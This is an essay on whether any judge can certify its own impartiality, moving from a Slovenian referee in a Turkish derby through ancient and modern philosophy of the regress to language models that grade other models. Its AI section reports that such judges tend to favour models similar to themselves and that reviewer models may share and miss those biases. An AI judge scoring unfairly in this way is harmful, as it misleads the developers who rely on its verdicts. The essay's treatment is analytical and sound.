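# Can a System Verify Its Own Objectivity? The Regress of Neutral Judges

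## What it means for a judge to check its own impartiality

A judge can be anyone or anything that gives verdicts on cases, such as a referee, a court, an examining board, or a computer program that grades essays. When people doubt that a judge is fair, they usually ask for another judge with no stake in the matter. But they can also doubt the second judge's fairness, and that of whoever vouches for the second judge. The regress of judges is this series, in which each judge needs another to certify its impartiality. Philosophers have argued over versions of it since antiquity. It is now an engineering problem as well, because companies that build AI systems use AI systems to grade them.

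### A foreign referee in Istanbul

A simple case arose in Turkish football in February 2025, when Galatasaray and Fenerbahçe, the two Istanbul clubs contending for the league title, were about to play each other. Galatasaray led by six points, and Fenerbahçe had often complained that Turkish referees favoured Galatasaray, according to the beIN Sports report *Foreign Referee Assigned for Galatasaray vs Fenerbahçe Match*. At both clubs' request, MyJoyOnline reported, the Turkish Football Federation brought in Slavko Vincic, a Slovenian who had refereed the previous season's Champions League final. No foreigner had refereed a Turkish league match since 1970.

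The match ended in a draw, and the appointment was well received. Fenerbahçe's manager, José Mourinho, congratulated Vincic, DW reported, but he was banned for four matches and fined for his remarks about match officials after the game. Within days the club asked for foreign referees in all its remaining matches that season, reasoning that nearly everyone had approved of the foreign team both before and after the match (Daily Sabah, 2025).

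Suppose a sceptical supporter had asked why anyone should trust a Slovenian referee. His record is the obvious evidence, since European football's governing body had given him its biggest club match. But relying on that record means trusting the governing body to judge referees, and the supporter can ask whether its selections are fair. A second judge helps only if there is reason to trust it, and that reason has to come from some source, such as a record, a reputation or an appointing body. Whoever doubted the first judge can doubt that source too.

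A judge cannot establish its own impartiality by vouching for itself. In July 2026, after a disputed match between Egypt and Argentina, the head of refereeing at FIFA, football's world governing body, defended his officials by saying "Nobody can influence us", according to The Pioneer's *FIFA Referees Chief defends VAR integrity amid Egypt-Argentina controversy* (2026). He may well have been right, but the head of a corrupt refereeing department would have said the same. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century philosopher discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, thought it ridiculous to try to find out whether a man is honest by asking him, because he will say yes either way.

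### Being impartial, knowing it and proving it

Disputes of this sort run three questions together. Is the judge in fact impartial? Can it know that it is? Can it prove it to someone who doubts it? (For an institution or a program, "know" is shorthand for having evidence good enough to settle the matter.)

A referee who makes every call correctly, whichever side it hurts, is impartial even if nobody has ever checked. A supporter who thinks he is crooked will not accept his record as proof, because the supporter disputes the very calls that make up the record. The referee cannot prove his impartiality to this supporter, but that failure is not evidence about how he referees. A judge can also satisfy everybody and still have a bias that nobody has noticed. Approval from both clubs was good for peace in the Turkish league, but it was weak evidence about Vincic's calls.

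Nobody can know a falsehood, so a judge that knows it is impartial must be impartial. A judge may also be impartial without knowing it, perhaps because it has never checked. Feeling impartial is weak evidence of being impartial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) points out that research on implicit bias suggests people who believe they are deciding without prejudice may be fooling themselves.

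The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses of "showing" that something is so. Showing in the epistemic sense requires a good argument from premises that one is justified in believing. Showing in the dialectical sense requires an argument that a particular audience accepts as sound. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if a sufficiently reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer has checked the process. On that theory, a good referee could learn that he is reliable by reviewing his own calls, but the supporter, who rejects the premises, would remain unconvinced.

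Many philosophers think this makes self-knowledge far too easy. The ancient sceptics held that people who cannot resolve a disagreement do not know the answer either, which would suggest that a judge who cannot prove its impartiality cannot know it is impartial. That dispute is still open. But even if the sceptics are right, the referee's calls are as fair as they were before anyone raised the question, because being unable to prove its impartiality does not make a judge partial.

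### Impartiality and objectivity

By the philosopher Bernard Gert's definition, a judge is impartial towards a group, in a given respect, if its decisions in that respect do not depend at all on which members of the group gain or lose by them. A referee who would give the same penalty if the teams swapped shirts is impartial between those teams in awarding penalties.

Gert defines impartiality as relative to a group ("towards whom") and a respect ("in what respect"), so the question "is this judge impartial?" has no answer until someone specifies both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a professor who has children and sits on a hiring committee. She may be impartial among her children in the care she gives them and impartial among the candidates in weighing their merits, yet still favor her own children over other people's. Showing that a judge is impartial in one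 of these ways therefore doesn't show that she is impartial in the others.

Impartiality also does not guarantee a correct verdict. Suppose a father promises an heirloom to his son Phil, then tosses a coin to decide whether Phil or his brother Bill gets it. The coin toss is impartial, but it ignores the promise, which is the only relevant fact.

An objective verdict must track the facts, which a coin toss doesn't do, and must not depend on the judge's particular standpoint. Two people may disagree about whether a room is hot, but a thermometer reading is objective in a way their impressions are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* begins with this idea of faithfulness to facts and connects it with the philosopher Thomas Nagel's "view from nowhere", a conception of the world that doesn't depend on any observer's position. If a judge could occupy such a view,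 the regress could end there, but the entry describes the chances of science reaching it as "fairly slim".

### Errors, seen from the front and from the back

*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, illustrates the kinds of error in human judgment with an example from a shooting range. There are four teams of five friends. Each team shares one rifle, and each person fires once. Team A's shots cluster tightly around the bull's-eye. Team B's cluster just as tightly, but away from it. Team C's are scattered widely around the centre, and Team D's are both scattered and off to one side.

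Team B shows *bias*, a systematic departure from the correct result in one direction. Team C shows *random error*, which Kahneman and his co-authors call noise. Its misses have no pattern. Team B's rifle probably has a bent gunsight, and since all five members fired it, they have a *shared bias*. They agree closely, and a sixth shot would probably land in the same wrong place.

From behind, the targets show only the holes, not the bull's-eye. The scatter of Teams C and D is still just as clear, but Teams A and B look the same. A viewer can fully measure random error from this side but can't tell the accurate team from the biased one.

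The bull's-eye corresponds to an *answer key*, a set of correct verdicts that someone knows independently of the judges under test, such as the list of right answers used to mark an arithmetic exam. Without one, comparing judges can reveal a serious error but not its direction. Kahneman and colleagues cite a study of American asylum cases assigned to judges at random, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Random assignment makes it very unlikely that the cases differed that much, so at least one of the two judges must have been far off, but we can't tell which from the percentages alone.

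Where no key exists, an *outside anchor* may still help. This is any check whose errors have different causes from the judge's. At the range, a second rifle with its own sight would serve, even if it were imperfect. If its faults are unrelated to the first rifle's, a common fault is unlikely to explain agreement between the two. In child protection, some case managers are much more willing than others to send children to foster care, and the children those managers sent more often had poor outcomes, with higher delinquency and lower earnings. Earnings are a crude measure of whether a decision was right, but they can serve as an outside anchor because a manager's temperament does not distort payroll records.

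Anchors and answer keys don't automatically end the regress, since someone has to establish that they are sound. The sociologist Harry Collins called the same difficulty in laboratories the "experimenter's regress". Scientists can trust a result only if the apparatus works, and they can tell that it works only if it gives correct results. His main case was the dispute among physicists in the 1970s over attempts to detect gravitational waves. Collins concluded that careers and the interests of the scientific community helped to break the circle. Allan Franklin, a physicist who became a philosopher of science, replied that scientists break it by reasoned means, such as calibrating the instrument and relying on apparatus whose underlying theory has strong independent support. These methods serve as outside anchors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Collins answered that what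 counts as "reasonable" is also a social matter, which shifted the dispute to the standards of reasoning without settling it. Still, Franklin's methods do catch faulty instruments, including those with a constant error that their own readings can't reveal.

### Who does the checking

A judge can check itself, or it can be checked by another judge of the same kind or by something whose errors have different causes. When researchers asked software developers on two separate days how long the same task would take, each developer's two estimates differed by 71% on average. This self-check exposed a lot of random error, but it could not have exposed a habit of optimism, because an optimist is optimistic on both days. A second developer might notice a mistake peculiar to the first, but would confirm the error if the whole profession underestimates. Timing the work would expose a shared underestimate,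 because a clock's errors don't come from optimism.

Whether a check counts as outside depends on the bias in question. If we suspect that Turkish referees favour Galatasaray, a Slovenian referee is a reasonable outside check, since he presumably lacks the local ties that might cause the bias. But if we suspect that referees everywhere favour the home side, the suspicion applies to him too. Calling a checker "independent" is therefore incomplete without saying which causes of error it is independent of.

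### Language models as judges

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and usually trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. An AI judge is a language model used to score, rank or check outputs, most often those of other models. The developer gives it the original question, one or more answers and, typically, a list of criteria. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) gives correctness, relevance, coherence and obedience to instructions as examples. The AI judge returns a score, a preference or a written critique. Unless the developer also supplies the right answer, the judge bases its verdict on whatever it learned in training.

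Developers use AI judges because the alternatives are too crude or too expensive for the number of outputs they need to evaluate. Older automatic scores, such as BLEU for translations and ROUGE for summaries, compare an output word by word with a text that a person wrote. They miss meaning, as *Who judges the judges?* (2026) notes, so a good answer in different words can score badly. People grasp meaning, but they are slow and some are expensive. *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for an expert oncologist, on tasks that can take several hours each. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) attributes the spread of AI judges to this shortage of affordable human evaluators. But AI judges have their own biases, including a tendency to favour models similar to themselves.

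To find such biases, researchers usually compare the AI judge's verdicts with human ones, but human verdicts are an unreliable standard. Human evaluators disagree among themselves and may struggle to assess very long or complex outputs, according to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025). *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) raises the more fundamental problem that evaluators may understand the criteria differently from the researchers who wrote them. If so, their scores do not measure the intended quality, and an AI judge that matched them perfectly would repeat the error.

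Some developers do not use a separate answer key. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most existing evaluation systems either treat the AI judge's output as the truth or apply rule-of-thumb corrections to it. Treating the output as the truth makes the judge its own answer key, so its measured bias is always zero. Another approach is to have language models review the verdicts of language models, as "judges of judges". Silva and colleagues consider this promising but list shared biases among the remaining problems. The reviewer may have the same bias as the judge it reviews, and so miss it.

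### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Philosophical argument can establish what a judge would need to know or prove its own impartiality, and whether it is ever unreasonable to demand further proof, but it cannot measure any actual judge's bias. Mathematical logic provides exact theorems about formal systems that prove statements about their own soundness, though these theorems depend on conditions that a court or a language model may not meet. Statistics can determine how much can be learned from patterns of agreement among judges when nobody knows the correct answers, and what must be assumed about the judges' errors to learn it.

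Measurement has to come from other sources. Studies of human judges can test whether people detect their own biases and whether a second checker helps. Experiments on AI judges allow tighter control, because researchers can change only the stated author of an answer and rerun the same judge thousands of times. The practice of AI companies also shows which of these checks developers rely on when one model's verdict helps decide what happens to the next model.

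## The argument that a further judge never settles the matter

Two ancient texts, the Chinese *Zhuangzi* and Sextus Empiricus's Greek *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, contain classic versions of the argument that calling in another judge cannot settle a dispute. In the *Zhuangzi*, the argument depends on whose side the new judge takes, while in the *Outlines* it depends on the standard the new judge applies.

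### Zhuangzi's four arbiters

The *Zhuangzi* is a compilation of writings by the Daoist philosopher Zhuangzi, who lived in the late fourth century BCE, and by later authors. In its second chapter, a speaker imagines debating his listener and asks whether winning would make the listener right. *If you prevail over me*, a short commentary from the French research laboratory ICAR, concludes that a good argument does not guarantee that the person making it is right. The speaker then looks for someone else to decide, asking, "Whom shall we call upon to put it right?" He considers four candidates and dismisses each by asking how that person can put it right, leaving the reader to supply the reasons.

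- An arbiter who agrees with you adds a voice to your side. If I had no reason to accept your view, I have no reason yet to accept his.
- An arbiter who agrees with me gives you the same complaint.
- An arbiter who disagrees with both of us has a view of his own. There are now three positions in dispute and still nobody to choose among them.
- An arbiter who agrees with both of us cannot do so on the point where we contradict each other. He can only endorse what we already share, and that leaves the quarrel where it was.

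The list is complete, because any arbiter either agrees with you or not, and with me or not, but it proves less than it seems to. Suppose you think a well is more than ten metres deep and I think it is shallower. We ask a surveyor who has no opinion, and she measures twelve metres. She now agrees with you, which makes her an arbiter of the first kind, yet it would be odd to hold that against her. It matters whether she agrees because of the well's depth or because of you. Agreeing with one side doesn't make a judge partial, since any judge who gets the answer right will agree with whoever already had it right.

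The argument still supports a narrower claim, that an arbiter's agreement with you carries no weight by itself. Any weight her verdict has must come from how she reached it. I can then ask how we know that she measured properly. The speaker anticipates this question and asks whether we should wait for yet another person to settle it.

Interpreters disagree about what Zhuangzi wants us to conclude. Sturgeon's *Zhuangzi, perspectives, and greater knowledge* develops a sceptical reading from work by Chris Fraser, in which the doubt covers only *ultimately* correct ways of drawing distinctions. Nobody in the *Zhuangzi* doubts that monkeys live in trees. Because the doubt is limited, the sceptic doesn't claim to know that nothing is knowable, which would invite the question "then how do you know that?" The limit also leaves room for a view to improve. A small bird in the *Zhuangzi* laughs at the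 long journeys of the giant Peng bird, but it could learn something by considering how its own short flights look to the Peng, even though neither bird's view is final.

A relativist reading goes further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Zhuangzi*, living creatures judge one thing right and another wrong, but nature does not. It offers many paths and favours none, and a judgement from no point of view is not a judgement. If so, a final arbiter would have nothing to get right, even if we could find one.

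Other interpreters take the passage as advice on how to argue without a judge. Two people can keep disagreeing, and learn from it, without anyone declaring a winner. Earlier in the same chapter, a keeper offers his monkeys three nuts in the morning and four in the evening, and they are furious. He then offers four in the morning and three in the evening, and they are delighted. The keeper ends the quarrel without ruling on it, but his method doesn't help when the question is whether a defendant committed the crime.

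### Sextus on parties to the dispute

Sextus was a physician and Pyrrhonist who lived around 200 CE. The Pyrrhonists were sceptics who met every argument with an equally strong opposing one and so came to suspend judgement. In Book I he observes that different kinds of animal have different constitutions and presumably receive different impressions of the same object. NovoScriptorium's *Ancient Skepticism (Part 4)* (2018) explains that we therefore cannot judge how the object really is, "because we are a party to the dispute". A human who rules that human senses are the accurate ones is judging their own case.

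Two football clubs in a dispute can bring in a foreign referee, but every judge of whether human or animal impressions are accurate is itself an animal. We can still find out a good deal despite being a party to the dispute. People discovered, with instruments and experiments, that bees see ultraviolet light and people don't. Our verdict lacks the authority an outsider's would have, but it can still be right, and we can still find particular faults in our own senses.

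### The dispute about the criterion

In Book II, Sextus turns from the judge to the criterion, the standard that tells true impressions from false ones. Philosophers disagreed about whether such a standard exists. Sextus argues that to decide the dispute we need a criterion that both sides accept, but to have one we must already have decided the dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* quotes his comparison with a portrait. Someone who has seen a picture of Socrates but never met him cannot tell whether it is a good likeness. In the same way, a mind that has only its impressions cannot compare them with the objects.

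Even a standard that both sides share may not settle their dispute. Carter (2018), in *Archimedean Metanorms*, considers the dispute between Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine over whether the sun goes round the earth. Galileo pointed to the moons he had seen through a telescope circling Jupiter, Bellarmine relied on Scripture, and each rejected the other's kind of evidence. They shared some standards, such as the rule that one may infer a statement from itself, but that rule has too little content to help either side. One of them would probably have rejected any standard with enough content to decide the matter. Zhuangzi's fourth arbiter has the same problem, because what both parties accept isn't enough to decide between them.

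Even a standard that was both neutral and decisive might not be enough. As Carter notes, the parties would also have to recognise it as such and know how to apply it to their case.

The American philosopher Richard Rorty concluded from Galileo's dispute that each side was justified relative to its own system and that nothing more could be said. Carter replies that the lack of a neutral standard supports relativism no better than it supports scepticism. There may also be a correct standard that one side cannot reach from the principles it already holds. So even if all four of Zhuangzi's arbiters failed, that would not show that either the sceptical or the relativist reading is right.

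The argument about the criterion has another gap, because we could have a criterion without having settled whether we do. The Epicureans, rivals of the sceptics, held that perception is a criterion of truth. If they were right, a sceptic who suspends judgement on their theory still has the criterion, and would lose it only through something like blinding himself. Likewise, a judge's standard can be sound even if no one has proved that it is.

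### Endless series, circle or bare assumption

Sextus also passes on a more general set of arguments, the Five Modes, which an ancient biographer credits to an earlier sceptic called Agrippa. Three of them form a trilemma. If someone asks for the grounds of a claim, then for the grounds of those grounds, and so on, the answers must either go on for ever with a new one each time, return to something already used, or stop at something that has no grounds.

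The supporter trusts the Slovenian referee because the European governing body chose him, trusts the governing body because an auditor approved it, and so on without end. Or he trusts the governing body because it chooses good referees like this one, which is circular, or he trusts it without giving a reason.

Most of the philosophers whom Sextus attacked, like Aristotle before them, preferred to stop at first principles. Sextus has three objections. If assuming something makes it credible, an opponent can make the opposite equally credible by assuming that instead. Assuming a truth without proof makes it look suspect. And if assumption is good enough, we could assume the disputed claim itself and skip the argument. The last objection is the most awkward for anyone who ends a dispute over a referee by declaring the governing body above suspicion, because they could have declared the same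 of the referee.

It is less clear how much follows from the trilemma. We needn't suspend judgement about a conclusion just because an argument for it is bad. If somebody says that the world will end tomorrow because Nostradamus predicted it, we should go on believing that it won't. The scholar Jonathan Barnes therefore reads Sextus as saying that we should suspend judgement if the defective argument is all we have to go on. On that reading, the trilemma can show that a particular chain of certificates doesn't support a judge, but not that the judge is unreliable or that no other evidence exists.

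### The argument in five premises

Put together, the argument against further judges runs as follows.

1. A judge's verdict settles a dispute only if the disputants have good reason to trust the judge.
2. They have good reason to trust a judge only if something else that they already have good reason to trust has certified it.
3. Whatever certifies a judge is itself acting as a judge, so it needs a certificate too.
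4. Judges cannot certify one another in a circle.
5. An endless series of certificates gives nobody good reason to trust the first judge.

Therefore no verdict ever settles a dispute. The argument is valid because premises 2 and 3 rule out stopping the series at an uncertified judge, and premises 4 and 5 rule out the alternatives. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

Premise 1 is acceptable if "settles" means giving both sides good reason to believe the verdict, but false if it means ending the dispute, since courts end disputes by limiting appeals.

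Premise 3 is true in the limited sense that even a clock or a measuring rope needs someone to read it, and the reader can make mistakes. But the original doubt need not apply to an outside anchor such as a stopwatch, so the doubter would need a new doubt, which they might not have.

Premise 4 seems plausible when two crooked officials vouch for each other. Whether a judge can draw support from its own long record is more contested. The argument depends mostly on the remaining two premises.

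### Can the series be endless without harm?

Some endless series are harmless, such as the whole numbers, each of which has a successor. A regress is vicious when each member depends on the next for the thing it is supposed to have. For example, if each debtor in a line will pay only once the next debtor has paid him, the first creditor gets nothing, however long the line is.

Peter Klein, an American philosopher who defends endless series of reasons, denies that anybody has to complete the series. He holds that a person needs to have a further reason available whenever a new doubt comes up. This means the matter is never finally settled, and the last reason offered at any given moment is still unsupported. Endless series are also easy to construct. A stick is longer than one metre if it is longer than two, longer than two if it is longer than three, and so on, so there are endless "reasons"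 to call even a ten-centimetre stick longer than a metre. Klein therefore has to restrict which reasons count, and any justification then comes from the restriction rather than from the series being endless.

David Atkinson and Jeanne Peijnenburg, who study the regress with probability theory, have a better result. Suppose that a judge is reliable with probability 0.9 if its certifier is reliable, and 0.3 if its certifier is not. Write *p* for the probability that the judge is reliable and *q* for the probability that the certifier is. Then

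*p* = 0.9*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.6*q*.

If the same numbers hold at every step, each step back multiplies the influence of the unknown certifier by 0.6, so after ten steps it is about 0.006. Whether the tenth certifier is perfectly reliable or completely unreliable, the first judge's probability lies between about 0.745 and 0.752. In an endless series, that probability is exactly 0.75.

So premise 5 is false as it stands. An endless series can give the first judge a definite probability of being reliable, and judges far along the series barely affect that probability. But the calculation needs the figures 0.9 and 0.3, and the doubter can ask where they came from. The series can do without a final judge, but it still depends on knowledge of how well certification works.

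### Does trust need a certificate first?

Premise 2 is the most vulnerable part of the argument. It demands a certificate *before* any trust, which is much stronger than the ordinary demand that we stop trusting a judge who gives us cause for doubt. If this were a general rule, it would also apply to the senses and memory, and nobody could begin to check anything. It would apply to the doubter too, who uses his own judgement when he decides that a certificate is missing.

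The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm is the best-known defender of the view that we can start without first proving that our starting point is reliable. Chisholm (1982), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, distinguishes the question of what we know from the question of how we decide whether we know it. The sceptic says we can't answer either until we have answered the other. "Methodists", in Chisholm's special sense, begin with a criterion and use it to sort beliefs. Chisholm thinks this is arbitrary, because they adopt a sweeping rule before they have any cases to support it. The empiricist David Hume, for example, began with the rule that knowledge must come from sensation, and ended up unable to say that physical objects exist.

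Chisholm calls his own approach particularism. He starts from clear cases, such as the fact that this is a hand, and works out the criterion from them, much as a person who can already recognise good and bad apples could write instructions for sorting them. He holds that we should trust the senses unless something about the particular occasion gives us reason not to, such as a memory of having been drugged. Chisholm also endorses a condition from Cardinal Mercier, a Belgian philosopher, that no outside authority can be the ultimate criterion, because we can raise the same doubts about the authority and must find in ourselves a sufficient reason to believe it. Mercier in effect accepts the regress of judges and concludes that it has to end in our own reasons for belief.

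Applied to judges, particularism means testing them on cases where the right verdict is obvious. If a referee disallows a clearly valid goal, he fails, and we don't need to prove a theory of refereeing first. But a biased referee can pass. He will probably get the obvious calls right, because everyone would notice if he didn't, and favour his club in the close ones. Clear cases expose incompetence and crude dishonesty, but we can learn about close calls from them only if we assume that the referee judges both in the same way.

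Chisholm concedes that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question", but adds that the sceptic does so too, by assuming that neither question has an independent answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* argues that the particularist not only fails to persuade the sceptic of the clear cases but has no reason to offer for them at all. It adds that Chisholm's remark that we do, after all, know many things merely repeats his starting point.

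Other philosophers have tried to do without a fixed starting point. Coherentists adjust beliefs about cases and beliefs about criteria to one another until they fit. Earl Conee starts from how things *seem*, and allows that the process might end in scepticism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this may avoid begging the question, but it lets a person use a method to conclude that the same method is good. Robert Amico argues that justifying any answer to the sceptic is impossible, like squaring the circle, and that once we see this the problem goes away. Sharon Ryan's objection seems right to me about the sceptic's demand. If no answer can satisfy that demand, the sceptic has won that point.

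None of these replies proves to a determined sceptic that a judge is reliable. But if trust needs only the absence of reasons for doubt, the regress is no longer automatic. The doubter has to produce a fresh reason for doubt at each step. Asking "and who certified *her*?" is not enough, and neither is an accusation alone, since otherwise anyone could disqualify any judge by complaining. Default trust is a rule about when it is reasonable to rely on a judge, and because a hidden bias gives no cause for doubt, a reasonable person who follows the rule will sometimes rely on a biased judge.

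### The Indian debate about validation

Indian philosophers argued over the same premise for more than a thousand years in debates about the *pramanas*, the means of knowledge, such as perception, inference and testimony. In the *Vigrahavyavartani*, Nagarjuna, a Buddhist philosopher of about the second century CE, asked his opponents how they establish these means of knowledge. If they use further means of knowledge, the series never ends. If they use none, they abandon their own principle and must explain the exception. If they appeal to the objects known by those means, their argument is circular, like saying that a father begets his son and the son begets his father. Nagarjuna also rejects the reply that a means of knowledge reveals itself as fire lights itself up, on the grounds that fire was never in the dark.

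The Nyaya school, which specialised in logic and the theory of knowledge, answered with the example of a scale. A merchant uses a scale to weigh gold, but he can also use gold of known weight to test a scale. The same thing can be the instrument in one inquiry and the object of another, so no judge is beyond examination. This reply still leaves something unexamined during each weighing. And if merchants originally weighed the gold on a scale with the same fault, the faulty scale will pass the test.

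A later dispute concerned whether a cognition is validated by itself or by something else. Kumarila, a seventh-century philosopher of the Mimamsa school, held that we are entitled to accept a cognition as it stands unless a later one contradicts it or we discover a defect in its source. Nyaya philosophers held that something else must confirm it. For example, a traveller sees what looks like water in the distance, walks up to it and drinks, and his success in drinking shows that it was water. Kumarila's side objected that the confirming experience would need confirmation too. Nyaya philosophers replied that we need a check only where there is doubt, and a man who has just quenched his thirst doesn't doubt that experience. Udayana, a later Nyaya philosopher, added that doubt ends when it contradicts the doubter's own conduct.

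In practice, both schools stop checking where doubt stops. Nyaya concedes that some experiences end an inquiry without having been tested themselves. Kumarila's position has a different weakness. He used the position to defend the authority of the Veda, the sacred scriptures, including their promise that certain sacrifices lead to heaven. No observation could contradict that promise, so the entitlement to believe it never lapsed. Default trust is reasonable when a judge's mistakes tend to come to light, but the absence of contrary evidence means very little if those mistakes would never show.

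### "Who decides?" as a way to block any decision

People can also use the regress to stall an inquiry. If a committee proposes an inquiry into biased refereeing, for example, a member who doesn't want one can ask who decides what counts as bias and, whatever the answer, who chose those people.

The question of who certifies a judge's neutrality applies equally to every possible judge, so it gives no reason to prefer one to another. It also applies to having no judge. If two teams refuse every referee, they will still quarrel over goals, and the more stubborn team will probably get its way, though nobody has certified that arrangement as neutral either. A person who blocks an inquiry until its members prove their impartiality leaves the current decision-makers in charge without asking them for the same proof.

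Sextus did not use his arguments this way. When critics objected that a sceptic who suspended judgement would be unable to act, he answered that sceptics follow their perceptions, their feelings, the customs and laws of their community, and the skills they have learned. A Pyrrhonist referee could therefore still call a foul, relying on perception and training.

"Who decides?" can be a very good question to ask about a particular candidate for arbiter. If the candidate turns out to be the club president's brother, that is a reason to look for someone else, because not everyone else is related to the president.

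## The argument that a judge cannot certify itself from its own record

A judge that cites its own record as evidence of its fairness forms the smallest possible circle of certificates, with only one member. A list of verdicts is evidence of fairness only if someone has established which of them were correct, and in the simplest version of the circle the judge does that too. Citing a record still sounds more respectable than simply declaring oneself fair, because anyone can look up the particular cases.

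### Ten out of ten

Suppose a judge decides ten cases, then marks each verdict against the one she believes is correct and gives herself ten out of ten. A second judge decides ten cases by tossing a coin and believes each resulting verdict is correct. When he marks himself the same way, he also scores ten.

A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. The careful judge and the coin-tosser were both certain to get a perfect score when marking themselves, so the ratio is 1 divided by 1. Evidence with a ratio of 1 should not change anyone's confidence, and a thousand more cases marked in the same way would still give a ratio of 1.

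Now suppose someone else has an answer key, drawn up independently, and nine of the first judge's ten verdicts match it. If she is right 90% of the time, each match had a probability of 0.9, against 0.5 for a coin, so each match multiplies the ratio by 1.8. The one miss had a probability of 0.1, against 0.5, and multiplies it by 0.2. The result is

1.8⁹ × 0.2 ≈ 40.

The record now favours "90% accurate" over "coin toss" by about 40 to 1. A sceptic who began by thinking "coin toss" a hundred times more likely should now think it only about two and a half times more likely, and another ten cases with the same result would persuade him that "90% accurate" is the more likely of the two.

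Even this record may not clear her of bias. Suppose the home side deserved to win nine of the ten cases, and her one mistake was ruling for it in the tenth. A judge who always rules for the home side would be certain to produce this record. A judge who is right 90% of the time, whichever side deserves to win, would produce it with probability 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.04. The same score of nine out of ten now favours the hypothesis of bias by about 26 to 1. An answer key makes it possible to detect a bias, but only if someone checks where the errors fall.

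Self-marking is sometimes useful. If the judges hid their old verdicts and decided all ten cases afresh, the coin-tosser would have only one chance in 1,024 of repeating every verdict, so the test would almost certainly expose him. It would not expose the judge who always favours the home side, because she would match her old verdicts perfectly.

### The fuel gauge and the coloured cards

Jonathan Vogel published the best-known philosophical example of a self-marked record in 2000. Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge reads, although she has never found out whether it works. In fact it works well. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets out her reasoning step by step. She sees that the gauge reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. From these she concludes that the reading matched the contents on this occasion. After doing this on many days, with various readings, and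 without ever checking the tank itself, she infers that the gauge is reliable.

Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. Most agree that it cannot show Roxanne that her gauge is reliable, but they have struggled to find the faulty step. If reliabilism is true, her beliefs about the fuel are justified because the gauge is reliable, and her beliefs about the readings are justified because her eyesight is. The rest is ordinary logic and generalisation. Titelbaum shows that the problem arises even without the generalisation. If Roxanne knew that the gauge was either always right or always wrong, she could deduce that it was always right from a single reading "checked" in her usual way.

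Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem extends beyond reliabilism to any theory on which a source can give someone knowledge before she knows that the source is reliable. Requiring her to know that first brings back the ancient problem of the criterion, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so knowledge seems to be either too easy to get or impossible.

Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, returns to the problem with an imaginary test of his own colour vision. Someone across the room holds up coloured cards. The first looks red to him, so he concludes that it is red and that his vision worked, and he goes through the rest of the pack in the same way. He knows before the first card goes up that he will pass, so passing cannot confirm anything. He allows one small exception, which is that the colours might have seemed unstable,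 and since they didn't, he has a little evidence that nothing is badly wrong. But stable colours don't rule out a consistent error, such as red things always looking green to him.

Cohen's new diagnosis is that no step is faulty. Anyone entitled to infer "it is red" from "it looks red" can work out, before seeing a card, that if the card looks red then it is red. So the test gives them no reason to trust their eyes that they didn't already have. One may well object that this lets them have a reason to believe something about the world without looking at it, and Cohen admits that it has an air of "pulling the rabbit out of the hat". But the self-marked record still can't certify the judge, since on Cohen's account too the cards add nothing.

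Titelbaum's explanation is easier to apply to judges. He calls an investigation "no-lose" if the investigator starts without good reason to believe a claim, knows that the inquiry will turn up no good reason to deny it, and knows that if the claim is true, she will end up justified in believing it. He argues that, except in a few odd cases, no correct theory of justification would allow no-lose investigations. In his story, a king wants to know whether a visiting jester is really a great seducer. He orders the jester to entertain the court with tales of his conquests, true ones if he has any and convincing inventions if he doesn't. The jester's tales all happen to be true, but the king has still learned nothing, because a jester with no conquests would have told much the same tales.

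A refereeing department that reviews its own decisions, using its own rulings as the standard, is in the king's position. The review may be entirely accurate, but a crooked department would have produced the same one.

### Alston's defence of circular support

The philosopher William Alston agreed that such reasoning is circular but denied that this always defeats it. In *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), he asks how anyone could show that the senses are reliable. Suppose you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. I can check by looking, but then I rely on my own senses. I could set up a camera, but somebody has to look at the photograph. The successful predictions of observational science don't help either, because we have to observe whether they came true. Alston calls a source of belief *basic* if every otherwise good argument for its reliability needs premises that come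 from that source. He thinks it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic.

The argument that our senses are reliable because of their good record has premises about goldfinches and trees, so its conclusion isn't among them. But we accept those premises only because we already rely on our senses. Alston named this use of a source's own evidence to defend it *epistemic circularity*.

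Alston's defence depends on how little it takes to be justified in believing the premises. If, as Chisholm holds, a woman may trust her eyes unless she has some reason not to, she can collect many justified beliefs about what she sees and reason from them to the reliability of her eyes, even if she had no justification for that conclusion before. A critic might insist that she also needs a justified belief that how things look is a reliable guide. Alston replies that, by the same standard, this richer condition would require a further justified belief that it was reliable, and so on for ever. Some condition has to be sufficient simply because it holds, and he sees no reason why that shouldn't be the first one.

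Alston admits that the argument has limits. It cannot persuade someone who really doubts the senses, who will doubt its premises too. It can reassure someone who relies on her eyes every day and wonders whether she is entitled to. Nobody can achieve what he calls full reflective justification, in which a person argues for every premise she uses and for every premise of those arguments, because anyone who tries soon has to assume what she set out to prove. In his image, we can tie down any particular belief as securely as we like, but we cannot also tie down every rope we use.

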